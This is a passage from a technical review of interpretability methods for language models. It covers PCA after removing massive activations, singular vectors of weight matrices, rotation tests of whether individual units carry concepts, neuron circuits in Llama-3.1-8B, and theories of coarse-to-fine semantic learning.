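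A cutoff on the norm can remove extreme tokens even when their positions are unknown. On Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. In layer 7, each cutoff removed 0.8% of the vectors and reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. In layer 30, the two lower cutoffs reduced it from 75% to 8%, but the highest removed nothing, so the distortion remained.

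Another option is to keep every token and subtract the first component from each vector:

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \big(v_1^\top (x-\mu)\big)\,v_1,$$

where $v_1$ is the component's direction. This also discards whatever ordinary tokens hold along that direction, so it is safest where the component really does reflect extreme values and little else.

The models still depend on this component. Replacing its value with the overall average raised Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the average for each token position left the loss at 2.60, so Llama depends on the value, but position alone is enough to supply it. The result is less clear for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the average for each position.

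### Computing the components

Once the extreme tokens are out, the mean has to be recomputed, because they affect that too. The researcher then stacks the $n$ centred vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. The covariance matrix and its eigenvectors are

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}X^\top X, \qquad C v_i = \lambda_i v_i, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$$

The unit vector $v_i$ is the $i$-th principal component, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along it. The component's share of the total variance is $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and a vector $x$ has score $v_i^\top(x-\mu)$ on it.

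The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same axes without forming $C$. It writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

$$X = U S V^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $S$ is zero except for the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ on its diagonal. Substituting the decomposition into the covariance formula gives $C = V S^\top S V^\top/(n-1)$. The columns of $V$ are therefore the principal components, and $\lambda_i = s_i^2/(n-1)$.

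### Components with nearly equal variance

In the dog, bird, oak and rose example, PCA could not fix the second and third components individually because their variances were equal. The same holds for any tie. If $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = \lambda$, then for any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$C(a v_1 + b v_2) = \lambda\,(a v_1 + b v_2),$$

so every direction in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is as good a component as any other.

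Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause almost as much trouble. Suppose sampling error adds a small spurious covariance $\varepsilon$ between two components. It rotates them by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

With variances near 1 and 10,000 independent vectors, the error $\varepsilon$ is typically about 0.01. An error of that size turns the axes by 22.5 degrees if the true variances are 1.00 and 0.98, but by only about 1 degree if they are 1.00 and 0.50. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so 10,000 tokens give a larger error than 10,000 independent vectors would. Running PCA separately on two halves of the sample, keeping each text entirely in one half, will show which components are unstable.

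Where the plane is stable but the axes are not, a further rotation can pick out particular axes by some other standard. Varimax looks for axes that each depend heavily on a few units and hardly at all on the rest. If $L_{ij}$ is the weight of unit $i$ in axis $j$, and there are $d$ units and $k$ axes, it chooses the rotation that maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} L_{ij}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} L_{ij}^2\right)^2\right].$$

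This form of varimax may make the axes easier to describe, but it favors the native basis. Unlike PCA, it finds directions that depend on the coordinate system the data are in. If its axes lie close to individual units, that is partly a result of the method.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the distribution of the scores instead. It first rescales the retained components to equal variance, then searches for a rotation that makes the scores as statistically independent as possible. In practice, it often looks for scores whose distribution is far from a bell curve, since a mixture of several independent variables tends to be closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. If the scores are all bell-shaped, ICA cannot single out a rotation. The rescaling also gives weak, noisy components the same influence as strong ones, so the number of components kept beforehand affects the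 result.

### How many axes to keep

A common rule is to keep the fewest components that cover 99% of the variance. Massive activations can make this rule meaningless. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component alone covers more than 99% of the variance, so the rule would keep a single axis that mostly measures norm.

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality*, the same rule gave counts on the order of a thousand, while TwoNN, the distance-based estimator of intrinsic dimension, gave about ten. To find out what affects each number, the researchers generated 17-word English sentences from a fixed template. In the freest version, they drew 12 word choices independently. In others, they tied neighbouring choices together in groups of two, three or four. Tying them in pairs, for example, left six independent choices. They also shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys its meaning but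 keeps its vocabulary. They measured surface complexity by the size of the sentences after compression with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program.

The PCA count followed surface complexity throughout training. The intrinsic dimension did too in newly initialised models, but by the end of training it reflected how much meaningful variation the sentences contained. A 99% cutoff may therefore keep many components that mainly tell strings of words apart, although an individual component could still track meaning. Keeping only the top ten components would not solve this, because the intrinsic dimension is not a count of straight axes.

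The counts also depend on the kind of text. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) treated the token vectors of each text as a separate cloud of points and estimated its intrinsic dimension from how the points connect at different scales. The average was about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopaedic text and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. The estimate correlated most strongly with the share of variance explained by roughly 60 principal components, so they suggest a linear dimension of about 60. This inference is indirect because it relies on where a correlation peaks rather than on a count of axes. The figure of 60 is also far below a thousand, but it describes the spread of tokens within one text, while the thousand describes the spread of final tokens across 10,000 texts.

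No cutoff recovers the number of meaningful axes. It is more defensible to keep the components that reappear in a second sample, and to choose that rule before looking at any labels.

### Reading the two ends

To guess what a component represents, a researcher sorts the texts or tokens by their scores and reads the ones at each end. Which end is "high" is arbitrary, because $v_i$ and $-v_i$ describe the same axis. Sometimes the ends form a contrast, such as praise and complaint, but sometimes only one end has a clear theme and the other is everything else.

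Reading only the passages at the extremes of an axis is risky, because a few odd tokens can suggest a name that fits none of the passages in between. When Pedashenko and colleagues interpreted SAE latents, they compared texts across several levels of activation, and the same precaution makes sense for principal components. If an axis tracks formality, passages near the middle should be moderately formal. A name that also fits the middle passages is still only a hypothesis, since people can find a theme in almost any list of twenty passages.

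### Axes read from the weights

Singular vectors of a weight matrix need no text sample. Applying SVD to a matrix $W$ that acts on a vector $h$ gives

$$W h = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i^\top h)\,u_i.$$

Each term takes the component of $h$ along the input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by $s_i$, and writes the result along the output direction $u_i$. Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, call each pair of input and output directions in an MLP layer a Detector-Effector Unit. They report finding the dominant pathways in the GPT-2 family orders of magnitude more efficiently than methods that train a second network. This speed is useful in practice, but it is little evidence that the pairs match concepts.

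An early example of this approach is a 2022 Alignment Forum post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black, cited in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026). They compared the singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices with the model's vector for each token and listed the best matches. Many of the lists had an obvious theme, while the lists from random matrices had none. This control shows that trained weights contain semantic structure. Showing that singular vectors capture that structure especially well would require comparing them with other directions in the same trained matrix.

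*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers decomposed the output weights of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and described each singular vector as a weighted mix of five phrases. For the top vector of one head, all five phrases concerned red things, such as "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and for another head they concerned winter. CLIP's directions are easier to put into words than those in the middle of a language model because CLIP places images and text in a shared space.

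Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked which singular directions a language model actually uses. They decomposed the matrices of its attention heads and MLP layers and gave every direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They then trained these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many directions as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{diag}(M)\|_1.$$

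The first term measures how far the altered predictions $p_M$ are from the original $p$, and the second penalises the sum of the weights in $M$. The tasks included choosing the right pronoun and working out which of two named people receives something. A small subset of directions closely reproduced the model's behaviour, and single attention heads combined several functions along different directions. Scaling certain directions shifted the model's predictions between "he" and "she", which is good evidence that some singular directions influence a nameable distinction, although Ahmad and colleagues found others hard to interpret. The axes come from the model's weights, but which ones are kept depends on prompts from a known task. Randomly rotated directions might also allow a sparse solution, so sparsity alone doesn't show that the singular vectors are special.

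There is also a theoretical reason to expect singular vectors to match features in attention heads. A head sets how strongly one token attends to another using a score $r^\top \Omega s$, where $r$ and $s$ are the two tokens' vectors and $\Omega$ is a weight matrix. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small network that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its head had to respond when the first token contained one chosen feature and the second contained another. After training, $\Omega$ had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features.

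They proved that in a simplified version of this setting the singular vectors are

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1,$$

where $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the directions of the chosen features, and $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how all the features are spread out. If they are spread evenly in every direction, both matrices are multiples of the identity and the match is exact. Otherwise the singular vectors generally tilt away from the features, though only slightly if the features overlap little.

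The match also held when the head had to detect 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, because training made the relevant features nearly perpendicular. Franco and colleagues gave the pairs target strengths that declined steadily from 26 to 7. Equal strengths could have produced equal singular values, which would have left the singular vectors as poorly determined as principal components with equal variances.

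If singular vectors match a model's features, a few singular directions should account for a head's attention to a given token. This prediction can be tested without observing the true features directly, which nobody can do in a real model. GPT-2 and Pythia both showed the predicted pattern. The result supports the theory that singular vectors match features, but the pattern might have other causes, and people may not be able to name the features that the vectors match.

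### Small singular values

It is tempting to keep only the directions with the largest singular values. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, give a reason for caution. They compared trained weight matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large matrix of random numbers. For an $m \times n$ matrix with $m \le n$ and entries of standard deviation $\sigma$, nearly all of them fall between

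$$\sigma\sqrt{n}\left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\sqrt{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\right).$$

Values outside this range suggest that training has changed the matrix. In a 768 by 3,072 matrix, typical of an MLP layer in a small model, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so a value can stand out by being too small or too large. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so a value can stand out only by being too large.

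The researchers then compared the singular vectors with the principal components of the activations entering each matrix. In one MLP layer of BERT, an older language model with 768 dimensions, the vectors with the largest and smallest singular values had a cosine of more than 0.5 with their best-matching component. A random direction's best match among 768 components would have a cosine of roughly 0.1. Vectors from the middle of the range matched much less well than those at the extremes.

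Removing small singular values can change a model's behaviour. In Pythia's MLP layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths, though removing the largest tenth did the most. In BERT, Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth hardly changed accuracy if they did it before training the model further on yes-or-no questions, but reduced accuracy sharply if they did it afterwards. A rule that keeps only the top singular vectors could therefore discard what a model learned late in training. These experiments don't show what, if anything, the small directions represent.

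### Is a sample-dependent axis intrinsic?

Principal components count as intrinsic axes here, even though the analyst chooses the text that produces the activations. Longer passages, a missing start marker or a change of genre can alter these components, so it might seem odd to call them properties of the model.

The singular vectors of a model's weight matrices can serve as candidate axes, but they have two limitations. A matrix may strongly amplify a direction that rarely appears in the model's activations on real text. The singular vectors can also change when the model's behaviour does not. For example, in an MLP layer with ReLU, doubling the weights and bias going into one neuron and halving the weights coming out of it leaves every output the same but generally changes the singular vectors of both matrices.

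A principal component depends on both the model and the kind of text it was computed from, so calling a direction "the third component of Llama-3-8B" is incomplete. Other researchers can check a claim that the component recurs in news, fiction and scientific prose. They would need to compare the directions themselves, since a component's share of the variance can change while its direction stays the same. Agreement with a singular vector of the weights would be further evidence that the axis isn't an accident of the sample. The overlaps in BERT suggest that such agreement is well above chance but may be far from complete. At a cosine of 0.5, three-quarters of a vector's squared length lies in other directions.

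## Testing whether individual units carry concepts

Units are the easiest candidate axes to examine, since reading one takes no calculation beyond running the model. Correlating every unit with sentiment labels and reporting the best match can mislead, because the best of 4,096 units may match well even if the native axes are arbitrary. The rotation test accounts for this by running the same search over randomly rotated axes.

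### How the rotation test works

The method began in computer vision. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues looked for units in image-recognition networks that responded to labelled concepts in images, such as particular objects or textures. When they randomly rotated a layer's axes, which preserves the layer's information, far fewer of the new axes matched a labelled concept than the original ones had.

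Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues studied the same question in brains and networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), and published the full study in 2026. De Varda and colleagues applied Khosla et al.'s procedure to language models, comparing a model's activation vectors with a target, which can be another model's units, brain recordings or human ratings of the same texts.

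1. Divide the texts into training, validation and test sets.
2. On the training texts, match each target to the unit that correlates with it most strongly. Negative correlations count too, because a unit that falls as pleasantness rises tracks it just as well as one that rises.
3. On the test texts, measure the correlation between each target and its matched unit, and average the results.
4. Rotate the model's axes at random and repeat the matching and scoring. Do this for ten rotations and average the scores.
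5. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score, and use that score as a ceiling.

If $X_i$ holds the values of unit $i$, $Y_j$ holds the values of target $j$, and there are $d$ targets, the matching and the score are

$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i \left|\rho\big(X_i^{\text{train}}, Y_j^{\text{train}}\big)\right|, \qquad s = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \sigma_j\,\rho\big(X_{i^*(j)}^{\text{test}}, Y_j^{\text{test}}\big),$$

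where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma_j$ is the sign it had on the training texts. Fixing both the match and its sign in advance means that a purely accidental match will average out to about zero on the test texts.

The imaginary model with two units shows why the comparison with rotated axes matters. Its direction for grammatical number had a cosine of 0.6 with the first unit and 0.8 with the second. If the activation vectors vary equally in every direction, these cosines are also the correlations, so the best unit scores 0.8. The better of two randomly rotated axes scores 0.90 on average, and the best rotation scores 1, so the second unit would fail the test despite its strong correlation.

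To search for the best rotation in thousands of dimensions, De Varda and colleagues write the rotation matrix as $Q = \exp(S)$, where $S^\top = -S$. Every such $S$ gives a valid rotation, so an ordinary training algorithm can adjust $S$ freely, whereas adjusting the entries of $Q$ one at a time would soon produce a matrix that isn't a rotation. The search starts from the native basis and keeps the rotation that scores best on the validation texts.

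The native axes should score the same as random ones if they are arbitrary, and as well as the best rotation if every target has its own unit. De Varda and colleagues also rotated the axes partway towards a random position to see whether the score falls steadily as the axes move away from the native basis.

### Twelve models and three kinds of target

The 12 models came from six families and had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers, and three were versions of Mamba, which processes text without attention. The researchers took the residual stream after each layer and averaged it over the tokens of a text. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because extreme values there had inflated their results. These massive activations can also dominate the first principal component.

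The comparison between models matched the units of Pythia-160M with those of the 11 other models and of a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start, using 627 sentences. It produced the averages of 0.27 and 0.25 mentioned earlier, which differed by 0.021 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two versions of Pythia-160M resembled each other most, with a native score of 0.30, but their gap was about the same size as the others. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more alike but did not noticeably increase the advantage of their native axes.

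The second target was brain activity, taken from existing scans of nine people reading the same sentences in two experiments. The researchers tried to predict the activity of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, from a single unit. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models did worse after rotation in both. The correlations were low partly because the measurements were noisy. Even the voxels chosen for their reliability correlated at only about 0.09 and 0.13 between scanning sessions. The second experiment's result became marginal when negative correlations no longer counted as matches, which de Varda and colleagues attribute to a peculiarity of the largest GPT-2 model.

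The third target, linguistic features, is the only one directly relevant to whether units carry concepts. The table gives the average gap between native and rotated axes, the number of models in which the native axes did better, and the score of the best rotation.

| Feature set | What the target records | Gap | Models | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Whether the word has the right ending | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
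| Syntax | Whether the sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories | Whether the noun fits, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "gems" | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Perception | Ratings of a word for six senses, such as sight and taste | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotion | Ratings of pleasantness, arousal and control | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The first three sets test something narrower than their subjects suggest. Some syntax items, for example, are labeled by whether the subject and verb agree, not by whether the subject is singular or plural, so a unit that tracked grammatical number perfectly could score badly. The emotion ratings, which cover 13,372 words, come closer to what people usually mean by a concept, and pleasantness in particular is close to sentiment. But the emotion set also has the most exceptions, since the native axes did no better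 than rotated ones in three of the 12 models.

The gap varied a good deal with the type of concept and the depth in the model. For invented words, it rose from 0.019 a quarter of the way through the models to 0.084 at the last layer, while for categories it fell from 0.068 to 0.023. Across the 12 types of syntactic construction, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 and was larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural rules, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. Still, the native axes did better on average in all eight comparisons at each of four depths, and 28 of the 32 results were statistically significant.

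### Why the ceiling is so much higher

The best rotation scored higher than the native axes for every model and every target. For the linguistic features, part of this advantage comes from the test itself, because each target is a single yes-or-no label and the search only has to turn one axis towards the direction that best predicts it. Scores of 0.6 to 0.8 therefore mainly show that a suitable direction exists, as they would for a linear classifier.

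De Varda and colleagues considered whether the ceiling was unfair because each feature set had its own rotation, while the native basis has to serve them all. They therefore searched for one rotation that would suit every set at once. Its scores were within 0.015 of those from the separate rotations. A shared rotation has plenty of room to fit the sets, because together they contain only 23 separate targets and even the smallest models have hundreds of axes. Still, the result shows that having to serve every set does not explain the native basis's lower scores. Training did not produce a coordinate system in which each of these properties has a fairly good axis, even though one exists.

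For brain responses, the native axes come closer to the ceiling. Using all the language-responsive voxels, random, native and best axes scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other, so the native axes covered about a third of the distance from random to best. But the data are noisy, so the search may have missed better rotations, which would make the native axes look closer to the ceiling than they are.

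### Sparse readouts and growth during training

A concept that has no unit to itself might still depend mostly on a few units. To test this, de Varda and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each linguistic feature from all the units in a layer, and measured how unevenly it spreads its weights. Their measure was kurtosis. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ with mean $\bar w$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - \bar w)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - \bar w)^2\right)^2} - 3.$$

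Kurtosis is about 0 if the weights follow a bell curve, and almost 1,000 if one unit out of 1,000 carries all the weight. In every model, kurtosis was higher for native axes than for rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues suggest that concentrating information in fewer units may reduce interference between features, though they did not test this. The researchers fitted the regression themselves. It shows that the features can be read from relatively few units, but later layers of the model may read them in some other way.

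The gap seems to come mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through 29 stages of training, each time comparing two models trained from different random starts. Before training, the average gap was 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and it had grown in all five sizes. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps, and the gap was still growing at the last step.

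In all but the smallest size, the gap between native and rotated axes slowly widened, while the correlation between matched units peaked between roughly 500 and 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. The growth in the gap was therefore not just a side effect of the models becoming more alike.

### Interpreting a small but consistent gap

The gap's consistency is good evidence that it is real. If native and rotated axes were equally good, the chance that all 12 comparisons would favour the same one would be $2 \times (1/2)^{12}$, or about 0.0005, the figure de Varda and colleagues report. That figure is somewhat too small because the comparisons aren't fully independent. Four of the models are versions of GPT-2, three are versions of Mamba, and every comparison between models involves Pythia-160M. But the same pattern also appears with brain responses and linguistic features, so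 a quirk of one model probably doesn't explain it.

More than nine-tenths of the correlation between matched units remains after a random rotation. A unit's correlation with a concept, or with a unit in another model, is therefore weak evidence that the unit is special, because a random axis would often correlate nearly as strongly.

An average gap of 0.021 is also compatible with very different models. Every unit might match its counterpart slightly better than a rotated axis would, or 5% of units might gain 0.42 each from the native basis while the rest gain nothing. In the second case, a few dozen units would be well worth naming. The high kurtosis is some evidence for this case, since it means that some units matter much more than others for a given feature, but it doesn't show that any unit tracks only one feature.

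*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported in 2023 that the units of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 directions of each kind in Pythia-70M, a model with 512 units per layer. For each direction, they gave GPT-4 several passages that strongly activated the direction and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activity on other passages. The direction's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

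They also looked at the unit that best represented apostrophes. Apostrophes accounted for a large share of its highest values but very few of its middle and lower ones. A short description of this unit would predict its activity badly, so it would get a low score.

The two findings can both be true because the 2023 test checks whether one description covers a given unit's behaviour, while the rotation test checks whether some unit tracks a given concept better than a random axis would. The apostrophe unit could fail the first test and pass the second. Noise could also easily hide a gap of a few hundredths in a comparison of 150 scores. The 2026 result therefore gives no reason to expect clean labels for residual-stream units, but it shows that they differ from random directions in what they track. Guda (2026) notes in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*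 that researchers had previously described the stream's privileged basis only as a set of anomalous axes, without identifying a function for them.

### Where the residual stream's axes could get their content

The leading explanation for the anomalous axes is the training algorithm, Adam. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected it, and Caples and Neuhaus tested the idea by replacing it. Adam can favour some axes over others because the path it takes depends on the choice of axes. If the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves along that line whichever axes describe it. Adam divides each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size, so its first step has the same length in both coordinates and follows the line (1, 1) instead. In the rotated axes of the two-unit example, the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam's first step would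 follow it exactly.

This explains how training can single out the native axes, but not why they should track grammar or pleasantness. De Varda and colleagues suggest a possible route through the MLP layers. Adam separately rescales the updates to each weight that connects a neuron to the stream. If one coordinate of the stream receives most of its input from a few neurons, it could respond to the same things as those neurons. Nobody has yet checked whether the most privileged coordinates get their input this way.

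A more general theory applies to neurons but not to the residual stream. Under the contravariance principle, hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so networks that learn the same hard task tend to resemble one another. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that this resemblance extends to single units. De Varda and colleagues say this argument requires a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. The residual stream has no such function, so the theory does not predict the gap they found there.

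Networks for vision and hearing show a much stronger effect. According to de Varda and colleagues' summary of a 2026 study by Khosla and colleagues, the native axes of these networks, and of the brain areas that process sights and sounds, matched across systems better than rotated axes did, and came much closer to the match achieved by the best rotation. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes axes in the brain's higher perceptual areas that respond selectively to faces, places and food, and that appear consistently in different people.

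De Varda and colleagues offer one reason language might differ from vision. A language model has to use the same activation vector for word endings, syntax, meaning and reasoning, which may push it to mix features that a vision network can keep apart. They leave open whether the difference comes from language itself or only from current language models. The vision and language studies share a method and an author, Meenakshi Khosla, so they are not fully independent evidence.

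### Neurons in the MLP layers

These language-model results all concern the residual stream. Neurons need separate treatment because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one individually, so the architecture singles out their axes regardless of the training algorithm. This does not mean that each neuron carries a concept. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues stress that such a privileged basis encourages features to align with its axes, but that they often don't.

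*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs for subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The researchers looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that reproduce the model's behaviour. They ranked the units by their estimated contribution on 300 pairs of sentences, each with one singular and one plural subject, then tested a circuit of the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs.

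Their main measure was faithfulness. They replaced every unit outside the circuit $C$ with its average value and measured $m$, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for all of the model's preference. The researchers also made the reverse check, replacing only the units in the circuit, which should make the preference disappear.

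Two changes from earlier work made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits. The first was to use the neurons themselves, just before $W_2$, instead of the MLP layer's output, where $W_2$ has already mixed them together. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller when the researchers ranked units with Integrated Gradients, a standard method that changes a unit's value in steps and averages its effect on the output. The second change was to rank units with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when calculating each unit's contribution. This removed the remaining difference. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons then gave almost perfect results on both measures. In two Gemma-2 models, neurons also did better than MLP outputs and were competitive with SAEs.

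Some neurons in these circuits track grammatical number. For sentences like the one about the secretaries, Arora and colleagues examined the neurons that contributed most at the subject's position. The top contributor, in layer 19, is negative on English plural subjects such as "they". Its positive values are harder to label, but seem to mark plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The second, in layer 17, is easier to label because it is positive on plural nouns in several languages.

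Changing neurons' values provides stronger evidence that they carry concepts than reading those values does. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for conversation to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires linking Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that contributed heavily to the answer, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Altering five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

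These results support a growing case for studying neurons directly. According to de Varda and colleagues, Nick Cammarata argues in the 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean* that neurons and the circuits they form are interpretable as they are. The evidence from circuits supports a weaker claim. A small circuit shows that a task needs few neurons, but each of those neurons may also respond to many unrelated things. When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP neurons, many of the latents were easier to describe than the neurons, although many others never activated. Arora and colleagues themselves say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

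Their experiments also don't compare neurons with randomly rotated neurons, only with SAE latents and other parts of the model. The hundredfold difference between neurons and MLP outputs suggests that the choice of axes matters a lot, but each layer also has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 outputs. Rotating the neurons before ranking them would separate the effect of the axes from the effect of their number.

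Circuits are better suited to finding specialised neurons than broad ones. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, and so did not seem specific to any task. A neuron that tracked a broad property of text, such as its formality or language, could appear in a similar pattern.

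## Testing whether the directions of greatest variance carry concepts

Properties such as formality and sentiment apply to a large share of text, so they could affect many activation vectors. This makes the principal components a natural place to look for them. A component with large variance doesn't necessarily carry a concept, since massive activations can produce a first component that mostly measures the vectors' norm. But there is a theory of why the leading components should reflect broad distinctions once those extreme values are removed.

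### Why coarse distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, wanted to explain why children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones. They studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties, such as being able to fly. One weight matrix turns the item $x$ into a hidden vector $h$, and a second turns $h$ into the predicted properties $\hat y$, with no nonlinear function in between:

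$$h = W^1 x, \qquad \hat y = W^2 h.$$

Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property that the others lack. The SVD of the table of items and properties splits it into patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Up to a common scale, the pattern that all four items share has a singular value of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has a singular value of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose have 1 each. The contrast between animals and plants is stronger because moving and having roots both separate the two groups, whereas only the properties unique to one item separate the canary from the salmon or the oak from the rose.

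Saxe and colleagues showed that such a network learns each pattern separately. If $s$ is a pattern's singular value and $a_0$ is its small initial strength in the network, its strength after time $t$ is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The strength rises from $a_0$ to $s$ along an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first because the update to each matrix is multiplied by the other matrix, and both start out small. As the matrices grow they speed up each other's growth, and the patterns with the largest singular values take off first.

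If $a_0$ is 0.001, the network has learned half of the difference between animals and plants at $t = 2.15\tau$, but only 7% of each finer contrast. By $t = 3\tau$, it has learned 95% of the broad difference and 29% of each finer one. A network with a single weight matrix would learn every pattern at the same relative rate, so learning broad differences first depends on having more than one layer.

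The same solution describes the hidden vectors. For item $i$, it gives

$$h_i = R\,\big[\sqrt{a_1}\,v_{1i},\ \sqrt{a_2}\,v_{2i},\ \dots\big]^\top,$$

where $v_{1i}$ is the item's position in the first pattern and $R$ is an arbitrary rotation. Each hidden unit is therefore an arbitrary mixture of the patterns. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance whichever way the data are rotated, so it recovers the patterns one by one, as long as no two have equal strength. In this theory, principal components should carry concepts even if units do not.

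The theory also implies that broad distinctions account for a smaller share of the variance as training goes on. In the four-item example, after centring, the distinction between animals and plants accounts for 86% of the variance at $t = 2.15\tau$, but only 46% once the network has learned everything.

Several of the assumptions behind this result don't hold for a language model. Saxe and colleagues assumed a linear network, very small initial weights, slow learning and roughly uncorrelated inputs. They also used plain gradient descent rather than Adam, and Adam favours the native axes. Their order of learning does match an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Even in the theory, though, the network first learns the pattern with the largest singular value, which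 will be a broad category only if many properties vary together with it.

### Learning from which words follow which

A language model can learn information similar to a list of properties from the contexts in which words appear. For example, "dog" and "shark" can both follow "the organism that hunts in groups is", but "tulip" cannot. Researchers had already linked word meanings to statistics about context in word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word by predicting its neighbours. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the idea to models that predict the next token.

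They start from a matrix with one row for each word and one column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 if it never does. After subtracting each column's average, they take the SVD of the resulting matrix $\tilde S$, and find that the trained word vectors $W$ approximately match its factors:

$$\tilde S = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad W \propto U \Sigma^{1/2} R.$$

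$R$ again allows for a rotation, so this result also favours principal components over units. Zhao and Thrampoulidis connect a simplified version of the training problem to the work of Saxe and colleagues, and use this connection to argue that the model learns the patterns with the largest singular values first.

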